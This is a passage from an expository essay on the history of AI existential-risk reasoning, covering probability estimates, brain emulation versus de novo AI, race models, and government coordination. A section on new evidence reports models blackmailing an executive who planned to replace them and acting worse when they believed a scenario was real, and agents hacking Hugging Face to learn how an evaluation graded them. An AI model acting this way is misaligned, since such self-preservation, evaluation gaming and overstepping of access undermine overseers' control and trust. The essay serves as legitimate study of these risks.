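The best reply is that the case for worrying about AI need not involve tiny probabilities. A 16% chance of catastrophe is far higher than the chance that the mugger's threat is real. According to Karnofsky, the institute's representatives wanted support only if it had strong arguments and operated effectively, and did not argue that a small chance of being right was enough. Karnofsky accepted that his adjustment ruled out only those existential risk charities that lacked a strong case that they could make a difference.

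This reply works for the size of the danger, but not necessarily for the value of a donation. Suppose a billion-dollar programme would certainly reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, it would save 80 million lives in expectation, at $12.50 each. If the programme has only a one in 1,000 chance of working this well, and otherwise does nothing, the cost rises to $12,500 per life, more than the few thousand dollars at which the best health charities can save one. At one in 100, the cost is $1,250, which is less than those charities need, even without counting future generations. So the chance that the work helps can matter more than the chance of disaster. *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) suggests that some supporters were comfortable backing work with only about a 15% chance of success, which is still far higher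 than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's wager.

Doubt about the reasoning can also be grounds for either less worry or more. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should be more hesitant to act on a probability when they are less sure of the reasoning behind it. Bostrom pointed out that such doubt can also raise the estimated risk. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is 1%. The possible mistake contributes a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, ten times the original figure. This is a good argument against near certainty that AI is safe, but it gives much less support to an estimate that is already 16%, since a mistake there could easily have made the figure too high.

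When Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, reviewed AI risk, MIRI and FHI each had only about $1 million a year. The reviewers were highly uncertain about the timing and speed of AI development, and even about the kind of system involved. But they had searched fairly hard for sophisticated arguments against preparing, including among senior computer scientists, and found the ones they encountered largely unconvincing. They eventually decided that preparation was justified despite the uncertainty because the danger was plausible and the stakes were extremely high, which is a weaker claim than saying any chance of danger is enough, and much easier to defend.

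### AI compared with other dangers

Even someone convinced that extinction matters more than anything else has to ask which causes of extinction are most likely. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, put this question to participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. The median answers for disasters before 2100 were:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
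|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

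Respondents thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. People who are isolated or immune tend to survive a virus, but a superintelligence might go looking for them. The difference between killing many people and killing everyone matters a great deal to anyone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning about the future, because humanity could recover from a disaster that killed a billion people. To someone who cares mainly about the next few decades, pandemics look more urgent.

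Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people tend to give a danger more weight when it is listed separately. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. Another reason for caution is that nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for first place, and few people would rank them so high today.

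Other early estimates were no more rigorous. According to *Global catastrophic risk*, an archived Wikipedia article, the philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30% over five centuries in 1996, which is about 7% a century if the risk is constant. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the long-term risk below 25%. By 2013 he described estimates of 10% to 20% for this century as fairly typical among people who had examined the issue, but admitted that the figures relied heavily on subjective judgement.

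The philosopher Toby Ord, also of FHI, published a more detailed set of estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in six overall. His estimates rank AI above pandemics, as the 2008 survey did, but this is weak confirmation because Ord belonged to the same small circle as the people who ran the survey.

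### Later estimates and new evidence

In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each assuming the earlier ones. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people could build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build it, and a 40% chance that it would be much harder to make such systems safe than to make unsafe ones that people still wanted to use. He then gave a 65% chance that some of these systems would seek power in harmful ways, a 40% chance that this would grow until humanity had lost power permanently, and a 95% chance that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. Critics objected that using six steps pushes the estimate down. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate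 to more than 10%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated their estimates for months, with rewards for persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster finished with a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI specialist with 3%. Both groups thought engineered pandemics were less likely than AI to cause extinction. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes that the two groups still disagreed about the danger even though they agreed on many quantitative predictions about future AI. The superforecasters seem to have been sceptical of arguments for catastrophe in general, which has often been a good habit.

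It has worked less well for predicting AI's abilities. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, though someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

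Researchers can now also observe how capable systems behave. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies in simulated workplaces with fictional people. In one scenario, a model with access to company email discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Most of the models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. A real incident followed in July 2026, when internal OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation would grade them. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, writes that about a thousand agents took part and coordinated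 through an improvised message board.

These incidents bear mainly on the third link of the chain, whether people would keep control. Suppose such behaviour is twice as likely in a world where people eventually lose control as in one where they don't. The 40% probability of losing control then rises to 57%, and the 16% for the whole chain rises to 23%. Someone who regards the incidents as ordinary early faults would use a ratio closer to one, which would barely change the estimate. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that people would keep control, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave worse when they think the situation is real.

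## Choosing which technologies to speed up or slow down

Someone who put the chance of losing control of AI at 16% still had to decide what to do about it. Few early researchers thought anyone could stop AI research altogether, because it needed little more than clever people and ordinary computers, and a successful AI could make its owners rich. But people may be able to influence whether a technology arrives before or after another one, even if they can't stop it.

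### Differential technological development

Bostrom turned this thought into a general policy, differential technological development, in the 2002 paper that defined existential risk. The policy is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Suppose terrorists will be able to engineer deadly viruses from 2040 whatever anyone does. If scientists find a way to make new vaccines within days by 2035, governments will have five years to build factories and practise, but if they don't find it until 2045, people will go five years without that protection.

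For AI, it was less obvious which technology could play the vaccine's role. The early researchers spent the most effort on whole brain emulation. At a workshop after one of the Singularity Institute's annual summits, almost everyone, including Yudkowsky and Hanson, said they hoped it would come before de novo AI. The exceptions were people trying to build general AI themselves. But someone can hope emulation comes first and still doubt that funding it would help.

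### The case for emulation first

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that emulations would be relatively well understood. A copy of a decent person would start out with that person's values, whereas a de novo AI would have whatever goals its programmers managed to give it. Because emulations would be much like people, others could also work out many of the rules and safeguards for them in advance.

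Salamon thought a world of emulations would be at most a temporary stage, because if human researchers can design AI, emulated ones can do it faster. She asked whether passing through this stage would make a controlled intelligence explosion more likely, compared with other lasting outcomes such as extinction or permanent totalitarianism.

She also argued that developing emulation first could give researchers more time to design a safe AI. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If an emulation project had a similar lead, and enough computers to run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to work on the design. At a hundred times human speed, they would have 400. Faster computers make AI programs harder for humans to keep up with, but emulated researchers would speed up too, so they could keep up with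 the programs they were experimenting with.

Employers of emulations could also restart the same person from the same moment repeatedly to test how that person behaved. Salamon recognised that this is rather horrible as well as useful for safety. A dictator could reset workers whenever their loyalty slipped. Copies of a single person might take over the economy, or competition might favour emulations that had lost everything except their job skills.

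### The case against hurrying it

Salamon thought outsiders could do little to speed up the computers that emulation needs, and that neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and so a natural place to spend money. But better computers, brain scanners and neuroscience would also help people build neuromorphic AI. A laboratory that worked out how the brain learns could use the method in a machine long before anyone could copy a whole person, and that machine might have much of the brain's ability without any person's values.

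Emulations of human brains might not stay human. Their owners could copy an emulation thousands of times, make small random changes to each copy, keep the cleverest and repeat. This might work without anyone understanding the brain, but then nobody would know what the changes had done to the person's values.

Whichever of AI and emulation came first, people would also have to survive the other. Sandberg (2011) compared the chances of surviving both in each order in *Organizations to "Speed Up" the Creation of AGI?*, a message to a mailing list. Let *P*<sub>1</sub> be the chance of surviving AI if it comes first, and *P*<sub>2</sub> the chance of then surviving emulation. Let *P*<sub>3</sub> be the chance of surviving emulation if it comes first, and *P*<sub>4</sub> the chance of then surviving AI. Emulation should come first if *P*<sub>3</sub>*P*<sub>4</sub> is larger than *P*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub>.

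Most of Sandberg's colleagues at FHI thought *P*<sub>2</sub> would be high, because a friendly superintelligence could help people handle emulation safely. Emulations would provide much more brainpower but would not be superintelligent, so they might not improve *P*<sub>4</sub> much. If *P*<sub>1</sub> is 50% and *P*<sub>2</sub> is 95%, the chance of surviving both is 47.5%. If *P*<sub>3</sub> is 80%, then *P*<sub>4</sub> has to be above 59% for emulation first to be better. The emulations would have to raise the chance of surviving AI by more than nine percentage points to make up for the danger they had added.

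Sandberg personally wanted to accelerate emulation. But he and his colleagues had spent a month analysing whether it would reduce the risk, and he found the remaining uncertainty "deeply annoying".

### The workshop of October 2011

The Singularity Institute considered the same question at a two-day workshop after its October 2011 summit. The group put the chance of a "win" at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first, whether or not its builders were aiming for Friendly AI. It also thought neuromorphic AI was likely to come before emulation. These and other considerations pointed in both directions, so the group relied on timing to decide. It thought that funding emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and that less time to prepare meant a lower chance of success. Its best guess was therefore that humanity should not accelerate emulation, though the institute acknowledged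 in its workshop report that the exercise had many shortcomings.

A simple calculation shows how timing could decide the matter. Suppose the chance of success is 30% if emulation comes first (a figure chosen only for illustration) and 14% otherwise. If *q* is the chance that emulation comes first, the overall chance of success is

0.30*q* + 0.14(1 − *q*).

When *q* is 20%, the total chance of success is 17.2%. A programme that raises *q* to 30% raises the total to 18.8%. But the programme might also bring everything forward, leaving less time to prepare. If that cut every chance of success by about 8.5%, an effect too small for anyone at the workshop to have ruled out, the 30% chance of success would fall to 27.5%, the 14% chance would fall to 12.8%, and the total would return to 17.2%.

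The one advantage of earlier arrival is that it leaves fewer years in which something else can go wrong. Sandberg estimated the risk of nuclear war from the Cuban missile crisis, which by some estimates had a one in three chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. One such crisis in 66 years gives a risk of about 0.5% a year. If the programme brought AI forward by five years, people would avoid about 2.5% of background risk, and the loss of preparation would have to cut the chances by nearly 11% to cancel the benefit. This calculation favours the programme, because humanity would probably survive a nuclear war.

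The same calculation can include the workshop's worry about neuromorphic AI. Suppose the chance of success is 10% if neuromorphic AI comes first. Each percentage point of probability that moves from de novo AI to emulation then adds 0.16 percentage points to the overall chance of success, while each point that moves to neuromorphic AI subtracts 0.04. The programme would still be worthwhile unless it moved more than four times as much probability to neuromorphic AI as to emulation. Such a large shift to neuromorphic AI is quite possible, because a neuromorphic design needs only part of what an emulation needs.

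The difference between the 30% and 14% estimates may overstate the benefit of changing which technology comes first. Emulation is most likely to come first if de novo AI turns out to be very hard, and in that case people would also have longer to prepare for AI. Part of the difference might therefore come from the difficulty of AI, which a programme to speed up brain scanning cannot change. This possibility strengthens the workshop's conclusion.

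### Dai and Nesov

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had also worked on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), asked whether the argument about timing counted equally against speeding up de novo AI. Muehlhauser agreed that it did. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had also recommended against speeding it up, as part of their advice on making a controlled intelligence explosion more likely than an uncontrolled one.

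Dai took the idea further than most. He had largely stopped working on decision theory because he thought it would help people build dangerous AI as much as safe AI. He also thought that even a complete solution would leave so many other problems that the chance of building a Friendly AI would remain tiny. He therefore wanted to wait until emulations or more intelligent humans could do the work. The only parts of that work that seemed safe to him were ethics and the study of how philosophy makes progress, and it is hard to fund much work on either. Emulation seemed to offer more research that would not also advance dangerous related technologies, though he said he knew less about it.

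Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, replied that decision theory and the theory of Friendly AI were inseparable, and that if everyone who cared about safety stopped working on them, humanity would lose by default. He also questioned the value of a delay, since a world that avoids catastrophe one year can suffer one the next, whereas a working Friendly AI would end the danger permanently. He reasoned that if catastrophe is otherwise certain eventually, hastening it does not make it more likely, and even a small chance of preventing it is a gain. Nesov added that a few people giving up decision theory would hardly slow anyone down. Dai pointed out that those few were a large share of the people trying to get decision theory right for AI.

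They also disagreed about what emulation would change. Nesov thought it would give reckless AI developers as much extra time as careful ones, so the careful ones would still have to win a race. Dai thought the race would at least be fairer. Friendly AI was much harder than ordinary AI, so its supporters would need far more people and money than everyone else to finish first, but they might need only a small lead if they worked on emulation instead. Whoever controlled most of the emulations would then have no pressing reason to build an AI. Nesov answered that they might build one anyway, out of "natural stupidity", and that people should develop enough theory beforehand to make waiting respectable.

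Dai's caution about decision theory now looks unnecessary, because developers built today's language models by training large networks, apparently with little help from decision theory. Nesov's argument for starting early has held up better. The emulations that were supposed to take over the work have not been built, and anyone who waited for them has lost fifteen years. But the theory Nesov wanted to finish first is also still unfinished.

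### Brain emulation in 2026

In his 2011 message, Sandberg bet that nobody would emulate more than an insect's brain within ten years. He was right by a wide margin. Biologists have had a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a roundworm with about 300 neurons for nearly four decades, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated the worm.

Brain emulation research has still made progress. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes several complete connectomes of adult fruit flies and models that reproduce parts of the flies' brain activity. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the roundworm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. A map of the connections also doesn't show how the neurons behave, and no one has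 recorded every firing of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* quotes Schons's guess that a first human emulation might come in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. Even this emulation would probably have fixed connections, so it could think for a short time but not learn. If superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow and took over the work, emulation would probably still take about a year, because neurons grown in a dish take months to mature and machines take weeks to prepare and slice a brain.

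The memo also undermines Salamon's argument about time. It estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 advanced AI chips, cost around $40,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times human speed. Signal delays between so many chips would rule out speeds above a hundred times human speed. At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives 20 years of thinking instead of 4,000. Better hardware would reduce the cost, but general AI would probably exist by then and do most of the same work far more cheaply.

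Some people reacted to faster AI progress by trying to hurry emulation after all. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023) included a talk on rethinking uploading if AI was only ten years away. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that included Sandberg, examined a proposal for a crash programme to develop uploading. By 2025 the institute was giving $5 million a year to neurotechnology for safe AI and running a $1 million prize for rough, "lo-fi" emulations, according to its *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025).

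### Whether outsiders can change the order

Emulation research is a small enough field that a rich donor could make a difference to it. A billion dollars would be roughly 10 to 50 times what the world spends on it in a year. But speeding up emulation wouldn't slow down AI, on which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Speeding up one of two technologies is most likely to change their order if they would otherwise have arrived close together. In 2011 nobody knew whether emulation and AI would. If the gap between them was equally likely to be any value in a fifty-year range that included zero, bringing emulation forward by one year without affecting AI would have raised its chance of coming first by two percentage points. The ten-point rise in the workshop example would have required bringing it forward by five years. AI now appears to be decades ahead, so even five years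 would probably not change the order.

The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by only about nine days, since AI will later redo most of the work. The only scenario it identifies in which this would matter is one where governments halt AI development and emulation has to be ready before the halt collapses. The memo puts the chance that emulations would be useful at 10%, the chance of such a halt at 10%, the reduction in risk if emulations arrive in time at ten percentage points, and the chance that nine days make the difference at 0.3%. Multiplying these gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million.

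The same money would bring general AI forward by perhaps one day. If an extra year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing a day raises it by about 27 in a million, which is nine times the benefit. All these inputs are guesses, but the consideration that broke the workshop's tie could still decide the question fifteen years later.

### Research that helps both sides

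*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a true emulation would be extremely valuable, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be bad. Scientists would learn to copy some of what makes brains intelligent well before they could copy a person, and AI developers would use what the scientists had learned. A single well-funded project might try to keep everything secret until it had finished, but a project that large and long would be very hard to keep secret.

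Using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data would make things worse. Suppose engineers know how a person's neurons respond from second to second but not how they change over a day, and train a program to fill in the slower changes with something that works. The result might behave like the person for half a minute and then slowly turn into something else. The machine would be more capable, but it would no longer be a faithful copy of the person, which was the reason to trust it.

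The same article makes the broader accusation that safety research has failed to solve its problem and has meaningfully sped up AI. There is some truth in this. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on people's judgements of their answers, to make machines do what people want. The technique also helped turn language models into products that huge numbers of people were willing to use, which brought more money into AI.

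One reader, replying to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, agreed with its case against projects that aim for a complete emulation but defended mapping the brain's connections. The reader thought that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning method, which would be dangerous to work out, and that drives such as compassion and loneliness depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere. Scientists characterise only about ten of these groups a year, so studying them all would take centuries at that rate. Large-scale maps could show which groups to study first, and what scientists learned might help them give an AI humane motives.

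The reader also suggested choosing research by asking whether developers need the result to build general AI. If they do, somebody will discover it before general AI arrives, and a safety researcher who publishes it early only saves developers time. But developers can build a powerful AI without knowing how to give it good goals, so that knowledge may never come unless somebody sets out to find it.

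This test is a better guide than a general policy of favouring "safety", a label that researchers can attach to almost anything. The article's author accepted that work on goals was probably safe, but doubted that it would succeed because it avoided the central questions about how intelligence works. The author also thought funders were too bad at telling good projects from bad ones for the test to be much use. The reader replied that past failures are a reason to demand a large benefit from any project that speeds up AI, but not to reject all such projects. If a year of preparation is again worth one percentage point of risk, a project that brings AI forward by a month has to lower the risk by more than a twelfth of a point. Funders can rarely estimate a project's effects this precisely, but they can at least ask which of the two is likely to be larger.

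### Hurrying or delaying AI itself

The workshop assumed that later was better. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, questions this from the point of view of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well and could stop them from ageing. Launching it at once then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of success is above 40/1,400, or about 3%. On these assumptions, even a 97% chance that everyone dies would be acceptable. Some readers found this monstrous. Bostrom answered that the simple model measures only life expectancy, and that his later models account for other factors, such as each extra year of life being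 worth less than the one before.

Even if a low chance of success would justify launching superintelligence, people can wait for better odds. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If a successful launch would save everyone still alive, a year's delay is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than 0.75% of its current value, for example from 50% to 50.4%. So even someone who cares only about people alive now should wait while safety research is making good progress and stop waiting when it stalls.

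Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best plan was to reach general AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan makes sense if safety research goes fastest once researchers have a nearly finished system to study. It also requires that developers can keep that system under control during the pause, and that they are willing to pause when they could make a fortune by deploying it.

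The pause could also give protective uses a head start. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and the programmers who repair the flaws, so its developer could give the programmers access first. This applies differential development to the uses of a single AI, which is much easier than reordering whole fields of science because one company can do it.

The case for speed depends heavily on ignoring future generations. Bostrom reasoned in 2003 that avoiding one percentage point of existential risk was worth millions of years of delay. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had also planned to analyse timing with future generations counted, but left this out to avoid making the paper even longer. A critic predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he was examining one component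 of a complete moral view, not necessarily the view he would endorse overall. But Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Others want a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan published in July 2026 to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", rather than the one year it might otherwise take. About 7% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. By the same rough arithmetic, the delay would still be worthwhile for people now alive, as a group, if it raised the chance of success from 50% to 54%. A far smaller improvement would be enough for anyone who also counts future generations. All the leading developers would have to slow down, because if a careful company did so alone, a less careful one might develop superintelligence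 first.

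## Races, governments and secrecy

Countries face the same problem as companies when they consider slowing down. By 2009 some writers had called for governments to regulate AI to allow more time to make it safe. Others replied that a country which held back would lose to one that didn't, and pointed to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman found important differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and favoured having states jointly control AI development.

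### More reason to agree, less ability to check

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) were mainly worried that an intelligence explosion would speed up research on every kind of weapon at once. Robot soldiers worried them less, since a country with slightly worse drones than its rival can still deter an attack with nuclear missiles. But if AI did ten years of military research each month, a country six months behind would face weapons sixty years ahead of its own, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. Leads of at least six months are common. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the American project and British scientists had worked on it.

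AI might also cause a catastrophe while people were still developing it. Everyone would share that risk, but the winner would get most of the benefit, so each country would have reason to accept more danger than was good for the world. The countries with the lowest estimates of the risk would be the most likely to take the lead, and those estimates would probably be too low. There is little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid such a risk. Physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely, so nobody had to make that choice.

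For both reasons, countries had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but an AI treaty would be much harder to enforce. Bomb-makers need rare materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every member country. Sanctions might come too late, because a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion could soon be strong enough to ignore them. A ban would also mean giving up enormous benefits to health and wealth to avoid a danger that nobody had yet seen.

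Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might eventually make enforcement possible. If such systems gave a few countries a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those countries could impose safety rules on everyone else and develop later systems slowly. But enforcement would begin only after those countries had won the race, and the others would have to trust them.

### A model of the race

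Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled part of this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

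Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is small, even a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions, but when *µ* is large, capability usually decides the race.

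Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of building a successful AI. If one team alone lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins about 56% of the time, and 90% of those wins are successes, so its chance of success rises to 50.8%. The other team has the same incentive. Both keep cutting safety until neither can gain by changing its own choice, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

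Near the equilibrium, reducing safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is an extra chance *ε* of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

with a maximum of 1. In the example, safety falls to 0.75, the risk of disaster is 25%, and each team's chance of success has dropped to 37.5%. Both teams would be better off if they had stayed safe.

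If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium level of safety is *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), which in this example is half the team's capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety of 0.2, and one with 1.4 chooses 0.7. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the size of the lead matters, and the leader chooses a safety equal to its lead divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can therefore afford a safety of 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety just below 0.2, and it would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 1.5:

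| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

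Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same moderate level of safety. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones gamble by cutting safety, because they would probably lose otherwise. This brings their scores closer to those of the strong teams, so each further cut in safety lets a team overtake more rivals. If two teams know that they are equally capable, the winner has to abandon all its precautions.

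This result depends on the limited role of information in the model. Teams can learn how close the race is, but they can't use information to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, because there are no agreements and each team chooses its safety level only once. Arms control works largely by letting each side see what the other is doing. The teams also know exactly how dangerous each level of safety is, so they have nothing to learn from one another's accidents. In a model that included either of these uses of information, openness might well make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues did warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

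In *AI arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, readers suggested other changes. One pointed out that a team may need some kinds of safety to make its AI work at all, so precautions wouldn't always slow it down. Another proposed adding a government regulator. In the 25% example, a rule that no team may go below a safety of 0.9 would cut the risk to 10%, as long as the regulator could enforce it on both teams.

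The economist James Miller thought companies might be even more reckless than this. He compared investing in a dangerous AI to betting on a horse when the world will end if it loses. An investor who thinks only about money can ignore the losing case, because money won't matter then. Salamon was more hopeful because nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone, which gives people a strong incentive to solve the problem together. That incentive is real but may not be enough, since no team in the model prefers a disaster to any other result, and they still end up with a 25% chance of one.

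### Whether to approach governments

Warning governments about AI could start an arms race between them. When Chalmers discussed the subject with people at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes their view that prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Muehlhauser thought that governments might pay for research on reducing the risk, but might also nationalise the leading AI groups, including the people working on safety. Not warning governments was also risky, since officials who first heard of the danger during a crisis would have no time to think about it.

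The history of nanotechnology suggested that warning governments about superintelligence could backfire. In 1986 Eric Drexler, who later proposed thinking of AI as a set of services, published a book about machines that could build things atom by atom. He described their enormous benefits and the danger that they might copy themselves out of control. The United States announced a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, but most of the money went to more conventional chemistry and materials science. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, publicly argued that Drexler was frightening children and that his machines were impossible. Drexler had helped make the field famous, but he had little say in what governments did with it. Officials who were warned about superintelligence might likewise remember only that AI was powerful, and fund more of it.

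Many people expected governments to take over AI development eventually. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites the Manhattan Project and the space race as evidence that the US government makes technical breakthroughs when it really tries. It also quotes Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, who thought governments would outspend any private company once they took superhuman AI seriously.

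How well they would handle it was a separate question, and MIRI asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look for evidence in history. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists six features that would make a past case resemble the arrival of general AI:

- The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world has little experience with it.
- A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
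- Preparing may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Most of the cases didn't fit well. Climate change was expected to harm poor people far more than the politicians in charge, so it is weak evidence of how leaders behave when their own lives are at risk. Solar storms can damage power grids and satellites, but even the highest damage estimate, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost the United States about $13 trillion. Smallpox had been around for thousands of years before governments eradicated it.

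The financial crisis was a better match. It hurt many powerful people, and they still failed to prevent it. Senior officials ignored a regulator, Brooksley Born, who had warned them about excessive borrowing, and no agency was clearly responsible for some of the risks. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would deal successfully with AI. He had based his impressions largely on one book, and MIRI published them as initial findings. The choice of cases may also have made leaders look worse than they are, because a disaster that officials prevent is less likely to become famous. One possible success, the response to chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was among the cases Sinick had barely begun to study.

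Muehlhauser thought the world's elites would "probably not" manage AI well. He collected other opinions in *Elites and AI*, where Sinick was one of the optimists. Sinick noted that only two nuclear weapons had ever been used in war, though the world had more than 10,000. But he had also thought that the Cuban missile crisis counted against elites even if the chance of all-out war was only 1%. Both readings are reasonable. Leaders can take terrible risks and avoid catastrophe by luck, so a short record without one is weak evidence of competence.

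Paul Christiano, another optimist, expected each problem of controlling AI to come after a slightly easier one with slightly smaller consequences. Companies would also have commercial reasons to fix systems that misbehaved. Dai feared that elites would scramble to slow AI down only at the last minute, when it was too late. The disagreement depends a lot on the speed of takeoff, because people can learn from small failures only if there is time between them and the large ones.

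### Keeping research secret

The same researchers had to decide what to publish about AI itself. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) named the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. *Types of information hazards* lists the kinds he distinguished. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something people could already have known. For AI, working code might be a data hazard and the insight behind it an idea hazard. Telling generals that AI will decide the next war might be an attention hazard.

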